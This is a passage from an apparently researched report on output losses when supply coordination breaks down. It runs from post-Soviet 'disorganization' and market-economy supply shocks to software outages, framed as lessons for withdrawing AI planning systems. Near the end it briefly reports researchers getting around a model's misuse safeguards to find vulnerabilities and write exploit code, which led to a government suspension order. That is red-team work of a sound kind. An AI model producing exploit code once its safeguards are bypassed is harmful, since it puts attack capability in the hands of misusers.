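complexity of industry *i* = 1 − the sum of φ*ᵢⱼ*² over all inputs *j*

An industry with a single input scores 0. With two inputs in equal shares, the score is 1 − (0.25 + 0.25), or 0.5, and with ten it is 0.9. Oil refining scores 0.24, bread 0.34, tractors and farm machinery 0.87, and medical equipment 0.94. Some scores look wrong, such as logging (0.88), which ranks as more complex than railway equipment (0.84), but Blanchard and Kremer chose not to overrule their formula.

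Output of the average good fell by 46 percent. The study used regressions to estimate how output growth varied with a good's complexity, holding other measured factors constant. The regressions allowed each country its own average, so the estimates compare goods within a country. Some versions also accounted for whether the good was durable, because people put off buying durable goods in any recession. Others included the rise in the industry's costs between 1990 and 1992, as a sign of lost subsidies.

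| Also taken into account | Coefficient on complexity | Standard error | Extra fall for a typical difference in complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | −37.7 | 11.3 | 6.0 points |
| Durability | −22.4 | 11.9 | 3.6 points |
| Cost growth | −56.1 | 11.1 | 9.0 points |
| Durability and cost growth | −43.2 | 12.0 | 6.9 points |

A typical difference here is one standard deviation, or 0.16 on the index, the gap between plywood and furniture. The last column multiplies this difference by the coefficient. Blanchard and Kremer's own figures are slightly lower, at roughly 3 percentage points with durability included and 5 to 8 without it. The coefficients imply a gap of 12 to 30 points between goods as far apart on the index as bread and tractors. Adding the ratio of world to domestic prices, another indicator of subsidies, hardly changed the results.

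The estimate with durability alone is the weakest. Its coefficient is less than twice its standard error, so it misses the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance. Complex goods are often durable, which makes it hard to separate the two explanations. Blanchard and Kremer also recorded durability only as yes or no. A tractor and a saucepan may both be durable but sell very differently in a recession, so some of the apparent effect of complexity could still come from durability.

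The index is also a noisy measure of the risk of hold-up. That risk depends on how many inputs have only one practical supplier, but the index reflects how many industries the inputs come from. A machine that needs five specialized parts from the same industry will score too low, and a product made from common materials supplied by many industries will score too high. Random errors of this kind would make the effect look smaller than it was. All the scores also come from Russian data and may fit Albania or Macedonia poorly.

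A more serious difficulty is that goods with complicated production may have been of lower quality. Aslund writes that Soviet industry lost more value the further it processed goods. Raw materials were excellent, metals and chemicals were shoddy, and consumer goods were worse still. On his account, goods with complicated production would have lost customers even if every supplier had delivered on time. The price and cost variables may capture some of this, but they do not measure quality directly.

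The regressions support Blanchard and Kremer's prediction, but they don't rule out that output of complex goods fell for other reasons. They also can't show how much of the average 46 percent fall came from disorganization, because they compare goods with one another and so don't measure anything that reduced the output of all of a country's goods equally.

### What firms said they were short of

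Surveys of managers come closer to the mechanism, because a firm whose supplier has failed to deliver can say so. In Russia, a regular survey asked about 500 industrial firms what was limiting their production, and 30 to 40 percent of them replied. These are the percentages that named each problem:

| Year | Materials | Demand | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 82 | 4 | 18 |
| 1992 | 46 | 51 | 45 |
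| 1993 | 23 | 41 | 62 |
| 1994 | 19 | 48 | 64 |
| 1995 | 22 | 47 | 64 |

The 82 percent figure for 1991 is hard to interpret because Russia did not free most prices until January 1992, and shortages are normal when the state holds prices too low. The later figures are better evidence, since about one firm in five still lacked materials three years after prices were freed.

The share of Polish firms reporting shortages of supplies or workers fell from 62 percent in October 1989 to 37 percent in January 1990, when the government freed most prices, and to 10 percent by April. From 1993 on, no more than 6 percent of Polish manufacturers reported a shortage of materials, and the Czech and Hungarian figures peaked at 9 and 11 percent. Firms in Western Europe reported similar levels. Shortages lasted longer in Bulgaria, Romania, Latvia and Lithuania, where the share was at times between 32 and 43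 percent. Blanchard and Kremer conclude that disorganization played a limited part in Central Europe, a larger one in Russia and the Baltics, and the largest in the other Soviet republics.

For those other republics, they rely mainly on a 1993 survey of Kyrgyzstan, where shortages of materials were the main business problem for 57 percent of food processors and 63 percent of wood and paper firms. Industries that bought more of their materials abroad reported no more shortages than the rest, which suggests that links inside the country had broken, not only trade between the former republics. However, prices were rising by 23 percent a month at the time, and that alone could have made suppliers reluctant to sell.

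Managers may also have meant different things by a shortage. Some had no supplier, while others probably had one that charged more than they could pay. Shortages can also result from falling output rather than cause it, because a factory that closes when demand falls leaves its remaining customers short of parts.

Russian firms lost between 7 and 18 percent of working hours to complete stoppages in the years 1992 to 1995, and lack of materials caused 35 to 53 percent of that lost time. Multiplying the two figures for each year puts the time lost to these shortages at about 4 to 6 percent of all working hours. Many plants presumably kept running at reduced speed with whatever they had, so the full loss was higher. Still, 4 to 6 percent is small beside a fall in Russian output of more than a third.

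Lack of demand caused at least as much idle time as lack of materials in most years, but the two are harder to separate than the surveys suggest. When a tractor factory runs out of axles and stops production, it also stops buying steel. The steel mill then reports a lack of demand, although the original cause was a shortage of axles.

### Tests on individual firms and foreign trade

Studies of individual firms can test whether disorganization affected the firms the theory predicts it would. In *Disorganization in the process of transition*, Konings and Walsh (1999) used data on 300 Ukrainian firms. Disorganization slowed employment and productivity growth in firms that had existed under planning, more so in those with outdated equipment, but made no difference to new private firms. This fits the theory well, because a new firm has no assigned suppliers to lose and can choose what to produce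 based on what it can buy.

In *Employment dynamics of newly established and traditional firms* (1999), the same two economists added 150 Russian firms and found that disorganization limited employment in Ukraine but not in Russia. They attribute the difference to the nature and timing of restructuring in the two countries. The Ukrainian finding may therefore not hold in other former Soviet countries.

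Marin and Schnitzer studied barter in Ukraine in 1997, when it made up about half of industrial sales. They asked each of 55 firms about three deals, and measured the complexity of each firm's production by its industry's score on Blanchard and Kremer's index. Firms with more complex production grew more slowly, as the theory predicts. But when Marin and Schnitzer controlled for the firms' overdue debts, barter and bank borrowing, the coefficient on complexity shrank from −10.6 to −0.6, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Complex producers may have struggled because they could not get credit.

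That reversal is somewhat uncertain, because banks may have lent to firms that were already growing. The sample was also small and contained only firms that bartered. A few of them grew far faster than the rest, and such outliers can strongly affect these estimates.

Barter prices are more direct evidence of hold-up. Suppliers charged on average 3.4 percent more in barter than for cash, and the difference was larger for more complex inputs, as one would expect if suppliers took advantage of buyers with few alternatives. Marin and Schnitzer also found support for their claim that a shortage of cash can protect a buyer. Firms with overdue debts above a quarter of their output grew faster than those with less debt. The advantage disappeared at higher levels of debt, and firms that owed other businesses more than half of their annual output did worse than the economy as a whole.

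Blanchard and Kremer's index left out foreign suppliers. *Extending the economics of disorganization* (2001) repeats their test for Ukraine and Kazakhstan and at first finds, as they did, that output fell more for goods with longer and more complex domestic supply chains. When the analysis includes the complexity of each industry's foreign trade, the significant factor becomes the complexity of trade with countries outside the CIS.

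Pankov (2017), in *Концепция дезорганизации в экономической литературе*, a Russian-language review of research on disorganization, explains that each additional imported input is another delivery that can fail, and that a factory that imported something probably had no suitable supplier at home. Much of this trade had run through the Council for Mutual Economic Assistance, the socialist countries' trading bloc, which dissolved in 1991. Afterwards, buyers had to pay in hard currency such as dollars, which many did not have.

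This weakens the claim that domestic supply chains were the main problem, but it fits the broader idea of disorganization, because governments had also arranged the foreign deliveries and factories lost them when the arrangement ended. The loss of these deliveries does make the lost output harder to attribute, since a Ukrainian factory could lose an imported part because nobody was coordinating the trade any more or because it had no dollars. Aslund is less troubled by the collapse of trade because he thinks the socialist countries had mostly been exchanging goods that nobody wanted, although he accepts that some viable trade suffered too.

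### Inflation, war and weak states

Some of these countries also went through very high inflation or war in the same years. Russian consumer prices rose by more than 1,500 percent in 1992, and Ukraine's by almost 5,000 percent in 1993. Wars broke out in the former Yugoslavia, the Caucasus, Moldova and Tajikistan. Using official data, Iwasaki and Kumo found that output at its lowest point averaged 55 percent of its old level in countries with higher inflation and 71 percent in those with lower inflation. It averaged 44 percent in countries with armed conflicts and 69 percent in those at peace.

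Such comparisons don't control for other differences between the groups, so Iwasaki and Kumo also did a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier research. They collected 3,279 estimates from 123 studies of growth in transition economies and converted them to partial correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and measure how closely two things move together when the study holds its other variables constant. By the usual standards for economics, inflation had a large negative effect on output and conflict had a medium negative effect. The legacy of socialism had a small negative effect, while market reforms and the structural changes that came with them had small positive effects.

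When Iwasaki and Kumo used only estimates for the 1990s, the correlation was −0.41 for inflation and −0.21 for the socialist legacy, which counts as medium. They also found signs that researchers had published statistically significant results too often. After they corrected for this, the effects of inflation, conflict and reform remained, but the effect of the socialist legacy was no longer clearly different from zero.

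This is strong evidence that inflation and war belong in any explanation. It is weaker evidence about disorganization, which is not one of the five factors. The closest factor is the socialist legacy, which researchers often measured by the number of years a country had spent under socialism. That is a poor measure of how many of its factories relied on a single supplier. Poland and Ukraine, for example, both had decades of planning but very different shortages afterwards.

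Inflation is also partly a result of falling output. When factories stop, the same amount of money is spent on fewer goods, and a government that loses their taxes may print more money. High inflation then makes it harder for firms to agree on prices or wait for payment. A high correlation between inflation and lost output therefore includes some of the damage from broken supply links, and nobody has cleanly separated the two effects.

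Partial price reform could produce shortages without any bargaining problem. If the state fixes the price that a steel mill can charge a state factory but lets private buyers offer more, the mill will sell to the private buyers, even where the factory would have made better use of the steel. Kevin Murphy, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny developed this explanation in 1992. It fits Russia's 82 percent in 1991 very well but the following years less well, because shortages continued after Russia had freed nearly all its prices. Blanchard and Kremer acknowledge that local authorities may still have kept some prices low and rationed the goods.

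A collapse in demand is a more convincing explanation for the fall in output in Poland than in most other countries. Aslund cites a calculation that shrinking inventories accounted for two-thirds of the fall in Poland's GDP in 1990. Firms had hoarded materials because they could not rely on deliveries. Once they could buy what they needed, they used up their stocks and ordered less. That part of the recession was almost the opposite of disorganization, because it resulted from supplies becoming more reliable. In *Shock Therapy versus Gradualism*, Popov doubts that weak demand explains the fall elsewhere, because prices in most transition economies were rising by several hundred percent or more.

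Popov attributes most of the fall in output to conditions inherited from central planning: too much heavy and military industry, too few services, and trade patterns that made no economic sense. Workers and capital had to move to other activities, but banks, housing markets and bankruptcy courts were too undeveloped for this to happen quickly. He finds that such starting conditions explain more than 60 percent of the differences in performance among 28 countries. Adding inflation and the strength of state institutions raises the figure to over 85 percent, and the degree of liberalization then no longer matters.

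Popov's starting conditions overlap with disorganization, because the countries with the most distorted industry and trade also tended to have the most specialized factories. His results cannot show whether output fell because resources were slow to move or because suppliers stopped delivering. Both are adjustment costs, but only the second is a loss of coordination between firms that could have kept producing.

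The evidence indicates that disorganization caused part of the fall in output. Complex goods did worse, shortages lasted longest where output fell most, and Ukraine's older firms suffered while its new ones did not. The evidence against a larger role is that few hours were lost to missing materials, the Russian firms showed no effect on employment, and credit was important in the barter data. Central Europe also lost 17 percent of its official GDP between 1989 and 1992 with few reported shortages after the first months, so a recession of that size can evidently happen without a breakdown in supply. Disorganization better explains some of the additional loss further east, where inflation, war and the break-up of the Soviet state also contributed.

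### Why Central Europe recovered and China grew

Factories in Central Europe had more alternative trading partners than those in the former Soviet Union. Soviet planners had deliberately specialized the republics, which did 90 percent of their trade with one another, so a plant in Kyrgyzstan might depend on a single supplier thousands of kilometres away. Polish and Czech industry was less specialized and closer to Western markets. Poland also opened its borders to imports in 1990, partly to stop domestic firms from exploiting their monopolies. By 1994, the countries of East-Central Europe, along with Estonia and Latvia, were exporting about as much to the European Union as one would expect from their size and distance. Blanchard and Kremer call their explanation of the regional difference speculative. Marin and Schnitzer similarly argue that the arrival of foreign firms gave Central European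 buyers other firms to deal with.

Poland and Hungary had also introduced some market reforms under communism, so their managers had some experience of finding customers and suppliers. Elsewhere, firms had to improvise. *Disorganisation or Self-Organisation?* uses firm-level data to document how business associations formed early in the transition and helped their members coordinate production and trade. The paper accepts that disorganization reduced output, but argues that research on the subject has paid too little attention to the substitutes firms created.

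The speed of reform seems to have mattered little, though economists spent much of the 1990s arguing about it. In Iwasaki and Kumo's meta-analysis, countries that had reformed further grew faster, but the pace of reform had no significant effect. Poland reformed very fast, and its shortages were largely over within months. Latvia and Lithuania also reformed quickly, but they had far fewer alternatives to their Soviet suppliers at the start, and their official output fell by more than 40 percent.

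Popov argues that gradual reform cannot be the reason for China's success, though China is the usual example in favor of going slowly, because Vietnam started from similar conditions and got similar results with much faster reforms. China's output grew from the beginning of its reforms, while the state continued to enforce quotas for deliveries to state factories. Vietnam freed most of its prices at once in 1989, made its currency convertible, and also grew without a recession.

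China was also less vulnerable to disorganization because its industry was simpler, which Blanchard and Kremer trace partly to Mao's policy of spreading production across many small factories. The government remained in control and was committed to keeping state firms in business, with subsidies if necessary, which may have given suppliers a reason to keep delivering. China's growth cannot show whether the simple industry or the strong state mattered more.

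Uzbekistan and Belarus seem to be a better test of keeping authority in place, because they had been part of the Soviet production network and their governments kept firm control of industry. Official output fell by about 18 percent in Uzbekistan and 34 percent in Belarus, compared with 55 percent in Ukraine. But state control can also keep worthless production going, and Aslund reports that Belarus did this by reviving its old industries after 1995. Unofficial business also shrank in both countries while it expanded in Russia and Ukraine. When Aslund includes it, output held up better in Russia and Ukraine than in Belarus, and almost as well in Russia as in Uzbekistan. Continued control may have prevented some of the disorder, but much of its apparent advantage comes from the official output figures, which economists trust least.

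## Broken supply chains and failed business software in market economies

A firm in an established market economy that loses a major supplier or its planning software can still rely on prices, enforceable contracts and other firms. Former Soviet factories had little of this when central planning ended. Losses in market economies still spread from the firms hit first to their customers and suppliers, a process economists call propagation. These losses have usually been far smaller than those of the transition, but they vary widely, for reasons that matter to anyone planning to withdraw an AI system.

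### When a cheap input matters

In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten proved a simple rule for how much trouble at one producer reduces the output of a whole economy:

percentage fall in GDP = producer's sales as a share of GDP × percentage fall in its productivity

Suppose a distributor's sales equal 0.1 percent of GDP and its productivity falls by 10 percent. GDP then falls by 0.01 percent, no matter who the distributor's customers are or how easily they could replace it. By this rule, the effect is easy to calculate from a company's sales, and even a very large firm's planning software would hardly matter to the economy.

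*The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) shows that the rule is reliable only for small shocks. Walmart and electricity production each have sales of roughly 4 percent of American GDP, so under the rule the same large shock to either would do equal damage. But shoppers can go to another store, while few businesses can work without power. When an input that is hard to replace becomes scarce, its price rises steeply and it takes up a growing share of spending. Each further loss of the input then does more damage than the one before, so a calculation based on the original share underestimates the total.

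A hypothetical economy shows how large the error can be. Suppose it spends 1 percent of its income on freight scheduling and 99 percent on everything else. Scheduling is hard to replace: if it becomes 10 percent dearer relative to everything else, people cut their relative use of it by only about 2 percent. (Economists would say that the elasticity of substitution is 0.2.) Let *A* be the productivity of scheduling and *Y* total output, both as fractions of their normal levels. If nobody can change jobs, Baqaee and Farhi's formula gives

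*Y* = (0.01 × *A*^(−4) + 0.99)^(−1/4)

If workers can move freely between scheduling and other work, it becomes

*Y* = (0.01 × *A*^(−0.8) + 0.99)^(−1.25)

Hulten's rule, which strictly speaking applies to logarithms, gives *Y* = *A*^0.01. The table compares the fall in total output under all three.

| Productivity of scheduling | Hulten's rule | Nobody can change jobs | Workers can move into scheduling |
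|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of normal | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 50% of normal | 0.7% | 3.4% | 0.9% |
| 20% of normal | 1.6% | 39% | 3.2% |
| 10% of normal | 2.3% | 68% | 6.3% |

The three estimates agree when the shock is small. If scheduling loses four-fifths of its productivity, however, Hulten's rule predicts that output falls by 1.6 percent, while output falls by 39 percent in the economy where nobody can change jobs. That economy still has its trucks, fuel and drivers, but most of them sit idle.

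The last column shows smaller losses because it assumes that enough workers can switch to the affected work. If software fails and people have to schedule freight by hand at a fifth of the old productivity, the share of the workforce doing this work rises from 1 to 3.5 percent, and total output falls by only 3.2 percent. Switching takes time and requires people who know how to schedule freight, so losses would be closer to the third column in the first days after a failure and closer to the last column in later months.

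The elasticity of 0.2 is an assumption, but not an extreme one. Baqaee and Farhi cite several studies that put the elasticity of substitution between inputs well below 1 over a few years, and sometimes very close to zero. They also estimate that the oil shocks of the 1970s reduced world output by 0.61 percent, compared with 0.23 percent under Hulten's rule. Their calculation in effect averages oil's sales share before and after the shocks, so the gap between the two estimates implies that the share more than quadrupled.

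A firm's input can usually be replaced easily with a rival's, even when the industry's output as a whole is hard to replace. If the 1 percent in the example were a single scheduling company with close competitors (an elasticity of 2), losing 80 percent of its productivity would reduce output by only 1.1 percent, less than Hulten's rule predicts. Losing the company altogether would reduce output by 2 percent. This is a strong reason to expect limited damage from withdrawing one provider's AI system, but potentially great damage from withdrawing every system of the same kind.

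Baqaee and Farhi assume that markets work efficiently, so their model has no hold-up and no supplier who refuses a worthwhile deal. The large losses in their model come only from the difficulty of replacing an input. Bargaining failures like those in Blanchard and Kremer's models would add to these losses.

### Losing suppliers to a war

In early 2014 Russia annexed Crimea, and Russian-backed separatists took over parts of the Donbas, an industrial region in eastern Ukraine. Crimea and the Donbas had produced about 18 percent of Ukraine's GDP. The rest of the country saw no fighting until 2022, yet by the end of 2016 its real output per person had fallen by 11 percent.

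In *Supply Chain Disruption and Reorganization*, Korovkin, Makarin and Miyauchi (2025) estimate how much of this resulted from broken supply links. They used records of all railway shipments between firms in Ukraine from 2012 to 2016, about 50 million shipments among some 6,400 firms. Railways carried 80 percent of the country's freight by weight and distance, excluding pipelines. From the records, they could identify which firms had traded with the conflict areas before anyone expected a conflict, and track that trade as it fell almost to zero by 2015.

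More than half of the firms elsewhere in Ukraine had traded with the conflict areas. Korovkin and his co-authors compared sales at these firms with sales at firms that had not, before and after 2014. The two groups had followed similar trends until then. Afterwards, sales at the firms that had traded there fell by about 17 percent relative to the others, and these firms were 7 percentage points more likely to stop reporting sales. The gap was still growing in 2018. The effects were similar whether a firm had lost suppliers or customers.

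The 17 percent is a difference between two groups of firms, not a measure of what the country lost. Almost all firms (97.6 percent) had at least one trading partner that had traded with the conflict areas, so the comparison group suffered too. But the comparison group also gained some customers from the struggling firms.

The shipments show that firms that lost suppliers found new ones elsewhere but also lost customers in parts of Ukraine the war had not touched. Presumably they could no longer deliver reliably, so buyers went to competitors. Firms that lost customers bought less, and some of their other trading partners dropped them.

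To estimate the total effect, Korovkin and his co-authors built a model of the Ukrainian economy in which firms choose their trading partners, then cut all links to the conflict areas. Output in the rest of the country fell by 5.5 percent in the model, half of the actual decline. When firms there could not change partners, output fell by 8.4 percent. Changing partners therefore prevented about a third of the loss. It further hurt firms that had depended on the conflict areas, because their customers could leave, but it moved business to firms that could still produce.

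These two figures come from a simulation, so they depend on the model. They also include a lasting loss as well as disruption, because even after every firm has found the best partner available, the country still has to do without the coal and steel of the occupied Donbas. That loss is closer to a forgone benefit. If 8.4 percent roughly describes the economy before firms find new partners and 5.5 percent the economy afterwards, then only the 2.9 points between them are temporary. On that reading, the disruption from losing a region that mattered greatly to Ukrainian industry cost a few percent of output, far less than the losses of the 1990s. Ukraine had many more firms to choose from in 2014 than in 1991, and its firms had two decades of experience in finding one another.

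### How far an earthquake's damage spread

The earthquake that struck north-eastern Japan on 11 March 2011, and the tsunami and nuclear accident that followed, destroyed factories but did not change how Japanese firms did business. The four worst-hit prefectures produced 4.6 percent of Japan's output, and their growth fell by 2.2 percentage points. That alone would have reduced national growth by about 0.1 percentage points, but the actual decline was about four times as large.

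Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020) traced the damage through a credit agency's records of about 750,000 firms and their main suppliers and customers. They compared the sales growth of firms close to the disaster in the supply chain with that of more distant firms:

| Link to firms in the disaster area | Fall in sales growth (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Customers | 3.8 |
| Customers' customers | 2.8 |
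| Suppliers | 3.1 |
| Suppliers' suppliers | 2.1 |

A firm could therefore lose sales because of damage at a company it had never dealt with. Carvalho and his co-authors used these results in a model of the whole economy and estimated that the disaster cut Japan's growth by 0.47 percentage points in the following year. They estimated that the loss would have been about half as large, at 0.21 points, without supply links between the disaster area and the rest of the country.

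Some of the damage that the model attributes to supply chains may have had other causes. Power stations were out of service into the summer, and the government ordered large electricity users in the Tokyo and Tohoku regions to cut consumption by 15 percent. However, the sales comparison is harder to explain by power shortages alone, because it depends on who traded with whom.

Firms linked to the affected areas lost far less in Japan than in Ukraine. Korovkin and his co-authors think this is because the Ukrainian shock was larger and lasted longer. In Japan, roads, railways and ports were largely working again by late March. National industrial production was down 13.4 percent in April, but its growth returned to the pre-earthquake rate within a year. Many firms could wait for their old suppliers instead of looking for new ones.

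The damage from a failure also depends on where it occurs. The average Japanese firm in the data has about five suppliers, but the hundred best-connected firms each have more than 4,000. Carvalho and his co-authors estimate that an earthquake in Tokai, a manufacturing hub in central Japan, could reduce growth by up to 2.17 percentage points in a severe case (one with more than a 10 percent chance of occurring within 30 years). A coordinating AI system that serves many firms would be a hub of this kind, even if it cost each of them very little.

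### Five software failures

Software failures are closer to a withdrawal, because they leave factories, vehicles and staff intact. The most expensive on record began on 27 June 2017, when Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, a program that made the data on infected computers unreadable. The target was Ukraine, and the program entered through tax software that firms there used. It then spread through multinational companies' networks to their offices around the world.

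At Maersk, the Danish shipping company, gates and phones stopped working at port terminals. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) reports that the company reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days. Volume fell by only 20 percent in the meantime, because employees handled the other 80 percent by hand. A 20 percent fall for ten days would reduce a quarter's volume by about 2 percent, which is close to what Maersk reported. In a statement reprinted in CILT(UK)'s *A.P. Møller*, the company said the recovery work had reduced third-quarter container volumes by 2.5 percent and raised the cost of moving each container by 3.9 percent. Fox Business' *Maersk Slides to 3Q Net Loss After Booking Impairment Charge* reports that Maersk put the total damage at $250 million to $300 million and expected none in the fourth quarter.

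Maersk's customers also lost money, as did those of FedEx, the drug company Merck and five other large listed firms hit by NotPetya. The eight firms reported losses of about $1.8 billion. Crosignani and his co-authors estimate that the firms' customers lost $7.3 billion in profits, four times as much. Nearly all of this fell on customers that had few other suppliers in the same industry or bought specialized goods and services, as one would expect if specificity makes a broken link expensive.

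Unlike the Japanese earthquake, NotPetya had no measurable effect on the suppliers of the firms it hit, or on the customers of those firms' customers. One likely reason is that the affected customers used up cash and drew on their bank credit lines, which allowed them to keep investing and to keep their workers. Few post-Soviet firms could have done this. The $7.3 billion is the profit lost by the affected customers, and some of it may have gone to competitors, so the loss to the world economy could have been smaller.

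The failure at Southwest Airlines in December 2022 was almost purely a loss of coordination. A winter storm disrupted every American airline, and most recovered within a few days. Southwest had aircraft, pilots and cabin crew available, but its crew-scheduling software could not keep up with so many changes, and the company lost track of where its crews were. Crew members waited on the phone for hours to report their location, while schedulers tried to match them to flights by hand. Southwest finally cut its schedule to about a third for several days to move crews and aircraft back into position. It cancelled more than 16,700 flights and estimated that the disruption cost it about $800 million before tax that quarter. The U.S. Department of Transportation counted over two million stranded passengers.

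On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's count. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the computers needed individual repairs. Parametrix, which insures against cloud outages, estimated that the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion. Delta Air Lines put its loss at about $500 million. Other airlines with the same fault returned to normal flying much sooner. Delta's crew-tracking software had fallen behind, as Southwest's had, and the airline cancelled some 7,000 flights in five days.

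Jaguar Land Rover (JLR), Britain's largest carmaker, shut down its computer systems after a cyberattack at the end of August 2025 and did not begin to restart production until 8 October. It reported £196 million in exceptional costs for the quarter, on top of the profit it lost on cars it had not built. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that rates the severity of cyberattacks, estimated that the attack cost the country £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000 organizations. Many of JLR's suppliers had nobody else to sell to, and the government guaranteed a loan of £1.5 billion to help the company support them. According to the Office for National Statistics, the fall in car production took 0.17 percentage points off Britain's GDP growth in September.

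On the night of 11 to 12 October 2026, attackers switched refrigerators in several hundred French supermarkets to defrost. They set the temperature to 50°C, according to Xinhua's *France : plusieurs centaines de supermarchés touchés par une cyberattaque* (2026), which cites the broadcaster BFM TV. Martin's *Cyberattack disrupts refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets* (2026) lists about 300 Intermarché and Netto stores and just under 100 Coopérative U stores. All reportedly used controllers from the Danish manufacturer Danfoss with older software.

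Estimates of the damage differ. *Hundreds of French supermarkets hit by cyberattack on refrigeration systems* (Euronews, 2026) reports that Intermarché had no figure on the first day, while BFM TV expected several million euros. The chain's chief executive later spoke of tens of millions in a single day, as quoted in *AI Experts Already Doomsday Prepping* (Landymore, 2026). The attack did not affect ordering or planning software, so it is the weakest comparison of the five. It is included because it destroyed the stock that normally protects a store when other systems fail.

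| Failure | Cause | Duration | Direct loss | Indirect loss | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maersk, 2017 | Malware (NotPetya) | 10 days to rebuild; effects for about two months | $250–300 million (Maersk) | $7.3 billion for customers of all eight firms hit (Crosignani and colleagues) | Manual handling of 80% of volume |
| Southwest, 2022 | Storm, then overloaded crew-scheduling software | About 10 days | About $800 million (Southwest) | Over 2 million stranded passengers (Department of Transportation); no estimate in money | Phone calls and manual scheduling, then a reduced timetable |
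| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Faulty update | 78 minutes for the update; days for many users | $5.4 billion for large American firms (Parametrix) | No separate estimate | Repair of computers by hand; paper procedures |
| JLR, 2025 | Cyberattack | Over 5 weeks without production | £196 million in exceptional costs, plus lost profit (JLR) | Part of a £1.9 billion total that includes JLR's own loss (Cyber Monitoring Centre) | None for production; loans and early payments for suppliers |
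| French supermarkets, 2026 | Attack on refrigeration controllers | One night | Several million euros (BFM TV) to tens of millions (Intermarché) | No estimate | Stores threw food away and called in engineers |

The losses in the table are not strictly comparable. Some are lost profits, others include repairs, and several are the companies' own estimates. The failures were also among the worst of their time. Most firms that lose a piece of software for a day never make the news, so the average failure costs much less.

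### What made some failures expensive

The length of an outage explains part of the difference, but it matters mainly relative to the stock held, since a store loses few sales until its shelves are empty. After NotPetya, Merck could not make enough of one vaccine and covered part of the shortfall by borrowing doses from a US government stockpile. An airline has no such option because it cannot store unsold seats. JLR was in a similar position. Car plants keep few parts and their suppliers have little room to store finished ones, so a stoppage reaches the suppliers within days.

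Inventories can also make a loss look larger than it is. Beiersdorf, the German maker of Nivea, reported that NotPetya had shifted €35 million of sales from one quarter to the next. Sales made a few weeks late cause the company some trouble but reduce its output very little.

Manual procedures worked much better at Maersk than at Southwest, although both companies had experienced staff. A dock worker with a paper list can unload one container without knowing what is happening to the others. A crew scheduler cannot treat flights separately, because a pilot assigned to Denver is unavailable in Chicago and may have reached the legal limit on working hours, so each correction creates new problems elsewhere. Manual work is therefore a good fallback when people can divide a task among themselves, but not when every decision depends on the others. Coordinating AI systems make many such interdependent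 decisions, which is often the reason for buying them. The work of UNFI's buyers and warehouse crews fell somewhere in between. They kept most food moving by hand, but with considerable extra labour and spoilage.

Even where manual work succeeds, it can last longer than anyone intended. TNT Express, a European delivery company that FedEx owns, was still using manual processes six weeks after NotPetya, and its customers were still receiving parcels and invoices late. FedEx lost $400 million, more than Maersk did.

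A failure spreads further when a company's systems are closely connected. NotPetya cost the advertising group WPP only about $15 million, partly because WPP had never fully integrated its systems. Columbia SIPA (2022), in a case study of Maersk, also stresses the value of dividing a network into separate segments. Planning software is usually useful because it is integrated. Software with data on every warehouse can move stock between them, but the same connection allows one fault to stop them all.

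The damage also depends on how many companies rely on the same system. When NotPetya stopped a supplier, customers with alternatives suffered little. The French supermarkets belonged to competing groups but used the same manufacturer's controllers, so a shopper who found the freezers empty at Intermarché might have found the same at Coopérative U. Other shops could easily fill the gap because only some 400 of France's many thousands of stores were affected, but they could not have done so if every chain had used the same equipment.

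The last difference is whether a company still knows the state of its own operations when the software stops. Southwest and Delta had to find out where their crews were before they could make a new plan, and the information they had became less useful every hour because people kept moving. Maersk came close to a similar problem. The journalist Andy Greenberg reported that NotPetya wiped nearly all the servers that held the map of the company's network and its users' access rights, and that a single copy survived in Ghana because a power cut had taken the office there offline. Without that copy, Maersk's recovery would have taken longer than ten days. False information can be worse than none, as security researchers whom Martin cites showed when they found that a compromised Danfoss controller could stop cooling while still displaying normal temperatures, though nobody knows whether this happened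 in France.

For a distributor that withdraws an AI planner, the equivalent is a current list of open orders, stock in each warehouse and promises to customers. Buyers can use it to start planning on the first morning, even if they work slowly. Without it, they may order goods that are already on the way and overlook goods that nobody has ordered.

### How a planned withdrawal differs

A company that chooses to withdraw a system can avoid many of these costs. It can pick a quiet month, whereas Southwest's software failed in the week of Christmas. It can build up stock first, save the data, and run the replacement alongside the old system until both give sensible results. It also has no infected computers to clean. Investigating the attack and restoring networks accounted for $84 million of the $180 million that NotPetya cost the food company Mondelez, and a planned withdrawal would involve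 little of that work.

These advantages shrink if the withdrawal is urgent. A regulator that finds a dangerous flaw may want the system off the same day, which leaves no time to build stock or train anyone. The data may be intact but unreliable, because a system withdrawn for making bad decisions has probably left many bad orders in the order book. Staff would then have to check the records before using them, as a company does after an attack.

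Announcing a shutdown in advance can itself cause losses. After NotPetya, affected customers were more likely to find new suppliers and stop buying from the firms that had failed them, even though the failure was over. If a distributor announces in March that its ordering system will shut down in June, some supermarkets may leave before June. This resembles Blanchard and Kremer's argument about state firms that everyone expected to close, but the distributor has better remedies. It can sign supply contracts that run past the shutdown date and agree to pay a penalty for late deliveries, and the supermarkets can expect a court to enforce both.

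## What happened when AI services were withdrawn or failed

Governments have ordered the removal of a widely used AI service at least three times, once in Italy in 2023 and twice in the United States in 2026. These cases are the closest thing to a real withdrawal of AI, but none involved a coordinating system like a distributor's planner, because people used the services mainly to write, program and summarize. Accidental outages are far more common, and in September 2026 several of the largest services failed at once.

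### A model withdrawn after three days

The American company Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse. Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one.

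At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. The order was an export control, which normally limits what leaves a country but can also cover foreigners who use a technology inside it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order.

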